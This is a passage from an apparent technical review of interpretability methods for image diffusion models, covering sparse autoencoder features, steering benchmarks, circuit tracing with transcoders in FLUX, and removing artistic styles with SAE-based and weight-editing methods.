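A search can only find features that the SAE has learned. To see how much these features depend on how the SAE is trained, Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs on SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, two small diffusion transformers that can generate an image in one step. They covered five layers, three SAE designs and five ways of preparing the activations or initialising the SAE. Each SAE had 18,432 features.

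In the most extreme case, a dictionary for an early layer of Nitro-1-PixArt explained 99.97% of the variance with only 1.5% of its features in use. Of 184 features that Xu and colleagues drew from it at random, only one was active in at least 64 of 1,000 images. Like the first FLUX.1 dictionaries, it reconstructed its activations well but offered few features to search.

A feature counts as "in use" here if it was active at least once in the last 256,000 positions seen in training. For Nitro-1-PixArt, that is about 62 images, so some features counted as unused may just respond to rare things. Still, an explained variance near 1 is weak evidence of how many concepts a user could look up.

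Reconstruction and usage tended to move in opposite directions. In all 30 matched comparisons, the latest layer had lower explained variance than the earliest and a larger share of its features in use. Starting the SAE's bias at the average activation, which has the same purpose as Simon and colleagues' centring, also increased usage in every matched comparison. In one SANA-Sprint dictionary, usage rose from 19.9% to 85.7%. At the early layer of Nitro-1-PixArt, however, it rose only from 1.5% to 7.4%, and the number of sampled features with enough images stayed at one.

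### A thousand edits

The steering test used 100 target concepts in ten contexts each, with edits such as making a green dress red, a wooden chair metal or a closed umbrella open. The prompt did not specify the property in half of the contexts and specified a competing one in the other half. Xu and colleagues ran every case with three seeds and used 15 dictionaries per model, all from a middle layer. They also reused the SANA-Sprint dictionaries in SANA, the slower model that served as its teacher in training.

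The target gain is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the query and a crop around the object. The damage is the visual change outside the object, measured with LPIPS as in Surkov and colleagues' benchmark. The first reference method rewrote the prompt to include the desired property. The second added a dense vector inside the object's outline, in the same way as a feature. This vector is the average activation inside the outline when generating from the rewritten prompt, minus the average when generating from the original prompt.

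The table shows target gain first and outside change second, both multiplied by 1,000. The single-feature rows are averages over the 15 dictionaries.

| Method | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single feature, direct query | 21.8 / 161 | 17.9 / 58 | 19.8 / 222 |
| Single feature, contrastive query | 30.6 / 160 | 19.9 / 52 | 28.4 / 239 |
| Dense vector | 38.8 / 147 | 29.0 / 60 | 34.8 / 219 |
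| Rewritten prompt | 37.9 / 393 | 36.4 / 290 | 39.3 / 421 |

The contrastive query had a higher gain than the direct one with every dictionary in all three models. The improvement was about 40% for the two SANA models and 11% for Nitro-1-PixArt. With the best dictionary for each model, a single feature chosen without a target image reached 86% of the dense vector's gain on SANA-Sprint, 78% on Nitro-1-PixArt and 86% on SANA. These figures may be too high, because the best dictionaries were picked by their results on the same benchmark. The averages over all dictionaries are 79%, 69% and 82%, respectively. Colours and patterns were easier to change than an object's state or shape.

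Better targeting didn't reliably reduce changes outside the mask. Moving from the direct to the contrastive query reduced these changes for 8 of the 15 dictionaries on SANA-Sprint and 14 of 15 on Nitro-1-PixArt, but increased them for all 15 on SANA. In the two SANA models, the single features also changed the surroundings slightly more than the dense vector did, and produced a smaller gain. Attention carries the effects beyond the mask. Xu and colleagues suggest that the results are inconsistent because the search relies on which patches activate a feature, while the change outside the mask depends on what the feature's decoder direction adds.

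Having more searchable features improved steering only up to a point. In each model, the three dictionaries with the fewest searchable features steered worst. Centring increased the number of searchable features for two of the SAE designs by a factor of 1.8 to 4.4 and improved the gain in 22 of 24 comparisons. Beyond that point, having more searchable features did not reliably lead to a higher gain. On Nitro-1-PixArt, a dictionary with 1,583 searchable features had a gain of 22.6, while one with 18,189 had a gain of 18.5.

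### How much the gains show

For each case, Xu and colleagues generated images at ten strengths and kept the one with the highest target gain. A user can do the same only if they have a way to score the images, so the results show what a feature can achieve when its strength is tuned. Taking the best of ten noisy scores also raises the average, even if the feature is irrelevant. The benchmark did not test randomly chosen features, which would have shown how large this effect is. The comparison between direct and contrastive queries is more reliable because both had ten attempts.

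This way of choosing the strength ignores damage outside the object. In one of the examples, doubling ρ from 0.15 to 0.30 did not increase the target gain but nearly doubled the change elsewhere. If Xu and colleagues had accepted a slightly lower gain, the change outside the object could have been considerably smaller for both the dense vector and the features.

The study also uses SigLIP 2 to find the feature, select the strength and score the result. If SigLIP 2 confuses "silk" with "shiny", the search may return a feature for shininess, and a shiny dress will still be scored as a success. The dense vector's direction doesn't depend on SigLIP 2, so the comparison may slightly favour the features. Scores from people or an unrelated vision model would test this.

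The comparison with the rewritten prompt is the least informative about damage. Rewriting the prompt could change the whole picture, whereas the vectors acted only inside the outline, so rewriting predictably changed much more outside it. A fairer test would confine the rewritten prompt to the outline too. Prompting had only one attempt per case, compared with ten for the vectors, but still had a higher average gain than single features in all three models. This agrees with AxBench, where prompting steered language models best.

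A feature can also be useful for detecting content, even if it doesn't steer the image. Xu and colleagues used 77 labelled images to find the SANA-Sprint feature that best separated nude from non-nude images, then tested it on 118 new images, including some of people in swimwear or with bare limbs. A randomly chosen nude image activated the feature more strongly than a randomly chosen non-nude one 98% of the time. The feature is therefore a good detector, but the experiment didn't test whether suppressing it would prevent nudity.

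### Setting the strength without generating images

Testing each edit by generating ten images is slow, and some methods also generate many images to choose the features. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) chooses features and tests edits using only activations, once a small set of example images exists. It uses Surkov and colleagues' dictionary for the "composition" block of SDXL Turbo. It ranks features by how much larger their share of the total activation is inside outlines of the concept than inside outlines of other concepts. It then keeps the fewest top-ranked features that give a linear classifier at least 95% of the accuracy it has with all the features.

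Baker trained a probe to recognise an object from the block's full activations and used it to set the strength for removing that object. The method increases the strength until the probe detects the object in at most 5% of the positions where it originally did, or until the strength reaches a fixed limit. The same features can also insert the object into another image, at a strength where the probe detects it in at least 95% of the edited positions.

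Baker tested removal on 20 kinds of objects in 50 styles. With the automatic strength, an image classifier no longer recognised the object in 68% of images, while it still recognised 99% of the other objects. The object survived in the other 32% of images, even though the method aimed to make it almost undetectable in the edited block. Baker notes that later blocks and the prompt, which still names the object, can restore it. Choosing the strength by generating and scoring images raised the removal rate to 83%. SAeUron, an earlier method that searches for features and strength in this way, reached 94%, but needed about 9,000 times as much computation as Baker's feature selection.

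The insertion results are harder to interpret. The score divides the change in the classifier's output for the inserted object by the average change for the other 19 objects. Both changes are absolute values, so an edit that made the object less recognisable could score just as well. The score was 2.0 with the automatic strength and 2.6 with the strength found for removal by generating images, the highest of any method tested. These scores show that the features affect the intended object more than the others, but not how often that object appears in the picture.

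## Tracing circuits in FLUX

A dictionary search can reveal a feature for "red", but not why that feature becomes active when the prompt asks for a white stop sign. To find out, researchers have to trace the computation backwards from the feature to the earlier features that activate it. Mazur and colleagues did this in FLUX.1 schnell, using four denoising steps per image. They adapted the method that Ameisen and colleagues developed for language models in *Circuit Tracing*.

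### Transcoders

The main obstacle is the MLP in each block. An SAE can list the features before and after it, but the connection between them runs through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. How much one feature contributes to another therefore depends on what else is active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got around this by training a sparse substitute for the MLP, called a *transcoder*. Its encoder and decoder have the same form as an SAE's, but its training minimises a different error:

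L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the MLP's input, TC(x) is the transcoder's output and z lists the feature strengths. Because a transcoder learns to produce the MLP's output instead of reproducing its own input, it can take the MLP's place. Each feature has an encoder vector e, its row of the encoder matrix W_enc, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction d, which it adds to the residual stream. If only the residual stream lies between two features, the first contributes this much to the second:

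contribution = z·(d · e′)

The product of d and the later feature's encoder vector e′ is the same for every input, and only the strength z changes. Dunefsky and colleagues could therefore learn about a feature from the weights alone. For one feature in GPT-2 small, they multiplied e by the vector of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to European surnames, mostly Polish. In a blind comparison on another model, they found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

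FLUX has 19 blocks that process text and image with separate weights. Mazur and colleagues trained one transcoder for the text stream and one for the image stream in each of the first 16, making 32 in total. Each transcoder has 49,152 features and receives the denoising step as an input. In a test on three blocks, transcoders were about as accurate as SAEs with the same number of active features, or slightly better. When transcoders replaced all 32 MLPs, FLUX still produced the same composition and objects, but fine details changed. The final latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the originals. Mazur and colleagues have released the trained transcoders and SAEs. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) also trains transcoders for FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, but uses them to remove concepts rather than to trace circuits.

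### Making the sum exact

Transcoders alone don't make the network linear, because attention and normalisation remain. Mazur and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model*, which is valid for one prompt, one seed and one denoising step. They run FLUX once and record its internal values. The replacement model then fixes the proportions in which each position takes information from the others, the number each normalisation divides by, and the set of active features in each transcoder. The information passed between positions can still change. The model also adds back the recorded difference between each transcoder's output and the real MLP's.

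The only operations left are additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. The input h that a target feature receives before its ReLU is therefore an exact sum:

h = b + ΣA

The constant b collects the biases and other fixed terms. Each A is the attribution of one source. For an earlier feature, it is

A = z·((g ⊙ gate) · d)

where z is the feature's strength, d is its decoder direction, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. The gate is the rescaling that FLUX applies to the MLP's output. The vector g says how much h would change if each number in the residual stream changed slightly, just after the source's block. One backward pass, the same kind of calculation that networks use in training, gives g for all earlier blocks and positions. Since it also runs through joint attention, a text feature at the word "dog" can have a direct attribution to an image feature.

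Suppose the target is a feature for red regions and the prompt asks for a white stop sign. A feature for "stop sign" might contribute 6, a feature for "white" −2, and everything else 1. The total is 5, so the red feature is active. Without the contribution from "stop sign", the total would be −1 and the ReLU would set the feature to zero.

The sum is exact only for the run that Mazur and colleagues recorded. Suppressing a feature in FLUX itself also changes where later positions attend and which features are active, so the graph can mispredict the result.

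### Growing and pruning the graph

One backward pass finds the direct sources of one feature. To find the sources of those sources, the program repeats the calculation, up to a limit of 1,000 features. In each round, it estimates how much every feature found so far influences the target through all known paths, then traces the 50 most influential. When it reaches the limit, it moves the contributions of untraced features into separate error nodes.

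At this stage, a feature that is active at 200 positions can appear as 200 nodes. The program merges them and adds up their attributions, which can hide a feature whose effects at different positions cancel. Each merged node keeps a map of where the feature was active, but the map doesn't show whether its effect on the target was positive or negative there. Finally, the program keeps the smallest set of nodes that accounts for 80% of the influence in each stream, and then the edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence.

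The table gives median sizes for 51 graphs whose target was an image feature.

| Stage | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Before merging | 10,356 | 1,442,714 |
| After merging positions | 900 | 272,805 |
| After pruning | 310 | 16,297 |

One graph takes about 40 minutes on an H100 GPU, including a check of its predictions. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 20 minutes for Gemma-3 answering a simple question about an image. Since 16,000 edges are still too many to read, Mazur and colleagues grouped related features, formed a hypothesis about the mechanism, and tested it by changing those features in the original FLUX.

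### How much the graph covers

For an average image feature, the earlier features in the pruned graph account for only 46% of h − b. Another 30% comes from error nodes, which combine the transcoders' mistakes with the features the search didn't trace. About 12% comes directly from the input to the first block, and the thresholds and pruning removed the rest. Graphs for text features are much more complete, with earlier features accounting for 84%.

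To test the graphs against the real model, Mazur and colleagues took 30 influential features from each graph, removed them from FLUX one at a time, and measured the change in the other 29. The median rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.69 for image targets and 0.56 for text targets. Ameisen and colleagues reported an average of 0.72 in a similar test on a language model. The graphs are therefore fairly good at predicting which effects will be large, but measured effects could differ by a factor of ten or more for the same predicted influence.

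The graphs show what information attention moved, but not why one position attended to another. They also leave out the text encoder, the last three blocks with separate weights for each stream, and the 38 blocks that use the same weights for both streams. These later blocks still run during an intervention and affect the final image, but the graphs can't show what they do with a feature.

The nodes may also depend on the transcoder's particular training run. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that in language models, about half of transcoder activity in late layers came from features that closely match a single MLP neuron. In one dictionary of about 32,000 features, roughly 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and 7,600 of those were neuron matches. Few of the features that didn't match a neuron reappeared. If FLUX's transcoders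 behave similarly, retraining them would replace many of the nodes, even if the new graphs predicted the effects of interventions equally well.

### When the text stream matters

Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image features at each of the four denoising steps and compared how much attribution came from each stream. The text stream's share fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. The share of edges that connect the two streams fell from 14.9% to 2.0%.

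The prompt still affects the last step, but mostly indirectly, through information from the prompt that earlier steps added to the noisy image. This information appears in the graph as image input.

An intervention supports this result. Mazur and colleagues multiplied the activations of the text features for "cat" by −30, using 12 prompts with three seeds each. Intervening in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the 36 images, while intervening in the last two removed it from none. This result fits the earlier finding that layout settles before style and detail.

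They repeated the graph measurements on two slower models, FLUX.1 dev with 50 steps and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 40. The table shows the text stream's share at matching noise levels, where t = 1 is pure noise.

| Noise level t | FLUX.1 schnell | FLUX.1 dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% | 77.9% | 91.5% |
| About 0.75 | 28.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| About 0.5 | 11.1% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
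| About 0.25 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 36.1% |

FLUX.1 dev starts lower because six of its 20 target features were barely active at the first step. Without them, its text share at that step is about 88%. The shift is much weaker in Stable Diffusion 3.5. About half of the attribution at its first step comes directly from the encoded prompt, without passing through any text feature. That share is still 17% at the lowest noise level, compared with about 1% in the two FLUX models. The graphs for Stable Diffusion 3.5 are also the least faithful of the three, with a median correlation of 0.57 between predicted and measured effects.

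### Concept and context features

The remaining experiments came from an exploratory search in which Mazur and colleagues inspected roughly 2,000 features, so they show what tracing can find but provide little evidence of how often it succeeds. Five of the ten human evaluations also report only one person's labels.

In the first example, "a baseball bat on a table", one text feature is active on the words "baseball bat", and its graph leads back to features for "baseball", "batter", "hand" and "glove". Mazur and colleagues call the bat feature a concept feature and the others context features. An SAE might also contain a glove feature, but it wouldn't show that this feature contributes to the bat feature.

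Mazur and colleagues suppressed the concept feature and the context features separately, each with a factor of −15, using 16 prompts and three seeds. Suppressing the concept feature replaced or removed the object in 45.8% of images, for instance by turning the bat into a ball. Suppressing the context features did this in only 6.3%. It usually left a plain wooden stick, and in 87.5% of images the object kept its shape but was no longer recognisable as a baseball bat. Suppressing the concept feature had that effect in 27.1%. When they suppressed both groups, a recognisable bat remained in 2.1%.

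The 87.5% figure depends heavily on who labels the images. With labels from Qwen3.6, a vision-language model, it drops to 37.5%, because the model often labeled the object a clear bat where people labeled it a stick. Its labels matched people's in only 49% of cases in this experiment, though they matched much more often in most of the other experiments. By its labels, the context features still left a stick more often than the concept feature did, but the effect is much smaller.

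The prompt "a bat" produced a flying animal with all five seeds Mazur and colleagues tried, but the graph still contained baseball features with positive attribution. In tests on ten prompts with three seeds each, strengthening the context features for baseball by a factor of 30 produced the baseball meaning in 33% of images, and a factor of 100 produced it in 70%.

### Turning a dog into a cat

An attribution can also be negative. In the graph of an image feature for cats, Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that is most active on the word "dog" and has many negative edges. They hypothesised that it keeps cat features inactive when the prompt is for a dog.

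They tested this on 36 images from 12 dog prompts. Suppressing only the dog features produced a cat in one image (2.8%), and suppressing only the feature with the negative edges produced none. Suppressing both produced a cat in 13 images (36.1%), even with weaker suppression (factors of −20 and −30 instead of −60).

Multiplying the feature's activation by −30 gives weaker evidence that it normally suppresses cats, because this makes its negative contribution positive and thirty times as large. The intervention may therefore push the image towards a cat rather than only remove the suppression of cat features. Setting the feature to zero would distinguish these two explanations.

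### Whether the graph chooses better features

Image models often ignore a requested colour when the object usually has a different one. For example, FLUX tends to draw a red sign when the prompt is "a white stop sign". In the graph of the red image feature, features that respond to "stop sign" have positive attributions and those that respond to "white" have negative ones. Mazur and colleagues therefore suppressed the red feature and three text features that the graph links to red objects.

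Changing four features could work better than changing one simply because it changes more, so the researchers compared the graph with three simpler ways of choosing the three extra features, using a factor of −80 throughout. The first took the text features most active on the prompt's words, and the second compared the prompt with a neutral one. The third, co-activation, took text features that tend to be active alongside the red feature across 48 prompts.

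The grid had eight prompts with 30 seeds each. According to the annotator, 36.2% of images showed the requested colour without intervention. The graph-based selection raised this to 82.1% and co-activation raised it to 76.7%, but the difference between the two wasn't significant. The graph-based selection destroyed the object in 13.8% of images, compared with 21.7% for co-activation. With Qwen3.6's labels, this gap shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 percentage points and was no longer significant.

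The advantage was larger on the other two models. The table uses Qwen3.6's labels and includes only cases where the object was red before the intervention. Each cell shows the percentage of cases with the requested colour, then the percentage with a destroyed object.

| How the three extra features were chosen | FLUX.1 schnell | FLUX.1 dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, red feature only | 21.6 / 0.0 | 19.3 / 2.4 | 22.2 / 0.0 |
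| Activity on the prompt's words | 52.3 / 0.0 | 19.3 / 42.2 | 36.4 / 1.0 |
| Contrast with neutral wording | 17.1 / 82.0 | 22.9 / 77.1 | 24.2 / 63.6 |
| Co-activation | 72.1 / 18.0 | 62.7 / 31.3 | 41.4 / 57.6 |
| Attribution graph | 79.3 / 13.5 | 81.9 / 7.2 | 65.7 / 33.3 |

This is the best evidence that tracing helps choose features to steer with, though it covers only one kind of problem. Mazur and colleagues didn't tune the strength for each rule, so a rule that destroyed many objects at −80 might have done better at a weaker strength. On FLUX.1 schnell, co-activation is a reasonable alternative for fixing only the colour, since it doesn't require a graph.

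Tracing a feature can also lead to a similar one that has fewer side effects when suppressed. Mazur and colleagues found a feature for reflections whose graph pointed mainly to a similar feature one block earlier. Suppressing the later feature often distorted the water or mirror as well as the reflection. Among images where the reflection disappeared or weakened, the surface stayed intact in 18 of 48 when they suppressed the later feature and 38 of 44 when they suppressed the earlier one. As a control, they suppressed two features with about 1% of the earlier feature's attribution, and all 85 images stayed the same. This shows that multiplying by a large factor doesn't change the image for every feature, although if these two were only weakly active, multiplying their activations would have little effect anyway.

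### Position, number and negation

In a prompt for a red house on the left and a blue car on the right, text features for "left" appear in the graph of the red feature. When the objects swap places in the prompt, features for "right" appear instead. Multiplying the "right" feature by 10 and the "left" feature by −10 put the red object on the right in 85% of images. Multiplying only the "left" feature by −10 did so in 39%. The usable range is narrow, since factors of 30 and −30 made 59 of 80 images unrecognisable.

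The graphs suggest that FLUX represents "more" and "fewer" better than exact counts. The graph for the prompt "five red apples" contained text features for every number from two to eight, plus "several". Mazur and colleagues then strengthened individual number features in prompts that asked for five objects. The images contained an average of 5.31 objects without an intervention, 4.33 with "three" strengthened, 5.49 with "four", 6.44 with "five" and 8.05 with "seven". Strengthening larger numbers produced more objects, but strengthening "five" moved the average further from five.

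Negation fails in a different way. The prompt "a room without a cat" activates text features for emptiness, yet FLUX usually draws a cat. The cat was absent from 8.75% of images without an intervention and from 12.5% after Mazur and colleagues multiplied the emptiness features by 30. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 images. FLUX's text stream therefore has features that respond to the negation, but they have almost no influence on whether a cat appears.

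## Finding and removing artistic styles

An object occupies a specific part of a picture, so a map of where a feature is active often shows what the feature represents. A style such as Van Gogh's is harder to locate because it affects brushwork, colour and outlines throughout the picture. A network could represent the style with one feature, spread it over several, or have no feature for it and produce it through features for yellow, blue and swirling texture. The difference matters to artists who don't want generators to imitate them, because suppressing a dedicated feature might leave other images unchanged, while suppressing yellow would change many of them.

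### Scoring and suppressing a style feature

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, removed styles and objects from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 without changing its weights. To decide where to intervene, they skipped each cross-attention block of the U-Net in turn. Skipping up.1.2 removed the style almost completely, and skipping up.1.1 damaged objects the most. They trained one SAE on the output of each of the two blocks. Each output is a 16 by 16 grid with 1,280 numbers at each position. Each SAE has 20,480 features, about 32 of which are active at a position. It covers all 50 denoising steps without receiving the step as an input.

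Cywiński and Deja built their training data from 1,600 short prompts about 20 kinds of objects, using each prompt in 51 versions, one plain and one for each of 50 styles. The data therefore contained every style they later removed, in 1,600 different scenes, which is important for interpreting the results.

To find the feature for a style, they gave each feature i a score at each denoising step t:

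score(i, t) = μ_style(i, t) / Σⱼ μ_style(j, t) − μ_other(i, t) / Σⱼ μ_other(j, t)

Here μ_style and μ_other are the feature's average strengths in images with and without the style. Each fraction is the feature's share of all feature activity. Suppose a feature for yellow has a share of 5% in Van Gogh images and 4% in other images, while a second feature has shares of 3% and 0.1%. The second feature gets the higher score, 0.029 against 0.010, even though the yellow feature has a larger share in the Van Gogh images. The score therefore favours features specific to the style over colours and textures that many styles share.

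For styles, Cywiński and Deja set the threshold so high that only one feature passed it at each step. Because they chose this number, it isn't evidence that the model represents a style with one feature. Better evidence would be that suppressing that feature is enough to remove the style.

They suppress it by changing its strength z at every position where z is above its overall average μ_all:

z′ = γ·μ_style·z

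The multiplier γ is negative, so the intervention pushes the image away from the style instead of only switching the feature off. For example, with γ = −1 and μ_style = 2, a strength of 3 becomes −6. Positions where the feature is weak stay as they are. The program then decodes the result and adds back the reconstruction error.

Two checks suggest that the chosen features represent the styles. Strengthening these features while the prompt was empty produced images in the corresponding styles, though Cywiński and Deja show only examples. A simple classifier that used only the chosen features also identified styles about as accurately as one that used all 20,480 features.

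### Results on UnlearnCanvas

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) introduced the test in *UnlearnCanvas*, a benchmark for removing concepts from image generators. They used a commercial stylisation service to render 400 photographs of 20 kinds of objects in 60 styles, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results. After a style or object is removed, an image classifier measures how often it is absent from the model's images and how often the model still produces the other styles and objects correctly.

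The table compares SAeUron with three methods that change the model's weights. ESD retrains the model to move away from the concept, and SalUn retrains only the weights that matter most for that concept. Unified Concept Editing (Gandikota et al., 2024) calculates new cross-attention weights directly so that an artist's name has the same effect as a neutral phrase. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
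|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 95.8 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 78.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |

For styles, SAeUron traded slightly less removal for much less damage to everything else. For objects, it removed the target less often than any of the other three methods, and SalUn did better than SAeUron in all three columns.

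The difference between styles and objects probably comes from where the network produces them. Skipping one block was enough to remove a style, but objects stayed visible even when Cywiński and Deja skipped the block that mattered most for objects. Changing a single block therefore controls an object less well, because other blocks can still produce it. Objects also needed more features, 1.9 on average, and more tuning. Cywiński and Deja set the multiplier γ separately for each object, from −1 for waterfalls to −30 for cats.

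*SAEmnesia* (2025) criticises SAeUron for this, arguing that training without labels can spread one concept over several features. Its own SAE uses labels during training to tie each concept to a single feature, and the paper's later abstract reports that it needs 96.67% less searching for settings than SAeUron. The method is useful for removing concepts, but it can't show how the image model itself represents them, because the training forces each concept into one feature.

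The high scores for styles also depend on which styles the benchmark contains. Each style in UnlearnCanvas is an effect that software applied in the same way to every photograph, and some, such as "Bricks" and "Mosaic", are close to textures. A classifier recognised 98% of the styles in images from the model fine-tuned on these effects. UnlearnCanvas reports a figure of 56.7% for the same test on a model fine-tuned on real paintings. A painter's work varies more than a software effect does, so one feature may represent it less well.

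Cywiński and Deja also trained an SAE on only 25 of the 50 styles. It removed those styles in 99.8% of cases and the other 25 in 51%. So the SAE partly generalises to new styles, but it seems to need many training examples of a style to learn a dedicated feature for it.

### One feature per style in newer models

Xu and colleagues tested styles with the same general-purpose dictionaries they had searched for features such as "red dress". They again used SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, without fine-tuning either model on the benchmark. They scored features much as SAeUron does, but chose one feature per style from the first pass through the network and used it throughout generation.

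The benchmark's classifier recognised fewer than 10% of the styles in images from these models, so Xu and colleagues trained a new classifier for each model. They kept only the ten styles that both classifiers recognised reliably. For each style they generated 40 images, using five seeds for each of eight kinds of objects. As a control, they generated the same images using a different style's rule, including its feature, threshold and strength.

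The table shows how often the classifier no longer recognised the style. For each model, it gives results for the dictionary that removed styles best while keeping average accuracy for other styles and for objects at 90% or more.

| Style | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 100% | 52.5% |
| Pencil Drawing | 100% | 87.5% |
| Mosaic | 100% | 32.5% |
| Ukiyoe | 75% | 2.5% |
| Blossom Season | 70% | 10% |
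| Watercolor | 67.5% | 50% |
| Comic Etch | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| Pop Art | 5% | 92.5% |
| Red Blue Ink | 5% | 0% |
| Neon Lines | 2.5% | 90% |
| Average | 53.8% | 44.0% |
| Average with another style's rule | 3.5% | 1.2% |

In the control, applying the wrong rule had no measurable effect, since the classifiers missed the style in 3.5% and 1.2% of images, the same rates as in the unmodified images. The removals therefore depend on the particular feature, not on disturbing the activations in general. With some other dictionaries, the removals were partly due to general disturbance. With one SANA-Sprint dictionary, the correct rule removed the target style in 89% of images, but the wrong rule also removed it in 49.5%, and the classifier recognised only 52.6% of the other styles.

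Neon Lines and Pop Art almost always survived in SANA-Sprint and almost always disappeared in Nitro-1-PixArt, while Mosaic showed the reverse pattern. Whether a single feature is enough to remove a style depends on the model and on what its dictionary learned, and doesn't seem to depend only on how simple the style is.

As in the steering benchmark, the averages are probably a little too high because the dictionaries were chosen using these same results. A style also counts as removed whenever the classifier assigns the image another label, so some successes still show the original style's brushwork or saturated colours. A feature may also belong to more than one style. Suppressing Pencil Drawing in Nitro-1-PixArt lowered recognition of the other nine styles to 77.8%, possibly because several of them also rely on drawn lines.

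### What a watercolour feature is made of

A style can have its own feature and still depend on simpler ones. Mazur and colleagues found an image feature in layer 11 of FLUX.1 schnell that responds to watercolour, and traced what activates it. The graph contained no features for the object in the picture. It led back to five stylistic components:

- three image features in layers 8 to 10, including one for clouds and steam and one for bright multicoloured things such as flags and coloured pencils;
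- a text feature for words such as "light haze" and "smoke";
- a text feature for phrases such as "pastel-colored" and "lavender-colored".

These five resemble the qualities a person might mention when describing watercolour. When Mazur and colleagues strengthened all five together for a painting of a cat, the washes became looser. Weakening them made the cat look more realistic. It remained the same cat in both cases.

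Like the style edits in TIDE, this is an example, not a measured result. Mazur and colleagues left it out of their blind evaluation because style has no clear criterion for success. They also didn't compare the five components with five unrelated features, or with the watercolour feature alone. Since such graphs leave much of an image feature's input unexplained, watercolour may also have other components.

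Suppressing the text features for watercolour worked only in the first two of the four denoising steps, as it did for "cat". Tinaz and colleagues found that style edits work best in the middle of generation, but they edited image activations. The best time to change a style therefore depends on whether the feature belongs to the text or image stream.

### Styles as subspaces

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, argue that artists' styles are too spread out for small, local edits. They took versions of Stable Diffusion from which a concept had already gone and copied their 16 cross-attention layers into the original model, one at a time. For each layer they measured how much it weakened the concept, giving a share p of the total effect. They summarised the spread as

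N = 1 / (16·Σp²)

N ranges from 1/16, when only one layer contributes, to 1, when all 16 layers contribute equally. Over more than 70 concepts of each type, N averaged 0.702 for artists' styles, 0.635 for objects and 0.229 for celebrities. Multiplying by 16 converts these averages to about 11 equally important layers for a style, 10 for an object and 4 for a celebrity.

Styles are therefore only slightly more spread out than objects. The measurement shows where one kind of weight edit takes effect, which may differ from where the model represents the style. It doesn't contradict SAeUron's result, because each layer adds to the residual stream, so many layers can contribute to a style that a single direction captures in a later layer.

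Their own method, CAPE, represents a style with 15 directions instead of one. It compares activations for three prompts: one with the target style and content, one with the same style and different content, and one with the same content and a different style. It looks for directions that the first two share, with a penalty for directions that the first and third share. During generation, it reduces the part of the self-attention keys and values that lies in the space U spanned by these directions:

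K′ = K − γ·proj_U(K)

V′ = V − γ·proj_U(V)

The strength γ is larger at positions where the style is stronger, such as the swirling sky in a Van Gogh picture. Using between 12 and 21 directions worked well. With fewer, some of the artist's colours and textures remained, and with many more, artefacts appeared.

This fits the idea that a style has several components, but the controls weaken the evidence. On new examples, the 15 directions responded about as strongly to shared content as to shared style (10.170 and 10.157). Removing random directions also weakened the style, lowering its CLIP score by 1.7 points, compared with 2.7 for CAPE's directions. So part of the effect doesn't depend on which 15 directions are removed, and the rest may not be specific to style.

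Across seven artists, CAPE changed textures more than the weight-editing methods did and kept the objects recognisable slightly more often. But it lowered the CLIP score for the artist's style by only 3.0 points, while two of the weight-editing methods lowered it by 4.3 and 4.9. Zhang and colleagues didn't include an SAE method in the comparison.

These experiments suggest that the number of features in a style depends partly on the dictionary. An SAE trained on many examples of a consistent style can learn a single feature for it, which can control the style well. The network may still compute the style in several places, and the feature may have simpler parts. But removing one feature often removed the style and left most other styles intact, so a style isn't always just a by-product of shared colour and texture features.

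### What SAE methods gain and lose

Before SAEs, the usual way to control styles was to change the model's weights. Unified Concept Editing does this, as does *Concept Sliders* (Gandikota et al., 2024), which adds weights that the user can make stronger or weaker. Neither method requires a dictionary, and both can in principle target any concept a user can describe in a prompt.

SAE methods make it easier to see what an intervention will affect, because a developer can look at the images and positions that activate a feature before suppressing it. For example, SAeUron's feature for the Bricks style is active on the brick pattern. The threshold limits the change to positions where the feature is strongly active. A developer can also use one dictionary for many removals. Cywiński and Deja removed six styles one after another, and the model kept its other abilities better than it did with the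 competing methods.

Removing a style with an SAE works only if the SAE's dictionary contains the right feature, and the SAE must first be trained. Training SAeUron's style SAE took 59 hours on one GPU, and using it makes generation about 10% slower. Preparing CAPE for one artist took 81 seconds, and CAPE hardly slowed generation.

Suppressing a style only hides it. The weights stay the same, so the model can still produce the style whenever the intervention is off, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge about CAPE. Hiding a style may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers, because users see only the output. It's not enough if someone publishes the weights or has promised an artist that the model no longer contains their style.

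Changing the weights doesn't guarantee deletion either. Cywiński and Deja argue that fine-tuning often masks a concept instead of removing it, and that it is hard to tell what the fine-tuning changed. Concepts erased by either kind of method can return. A low recognition rate on a benchmark therefore shows only that the model rarely produced the style under the tested conditions, not that the style is gone.

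## Concept vectors in the text encoder and the image network

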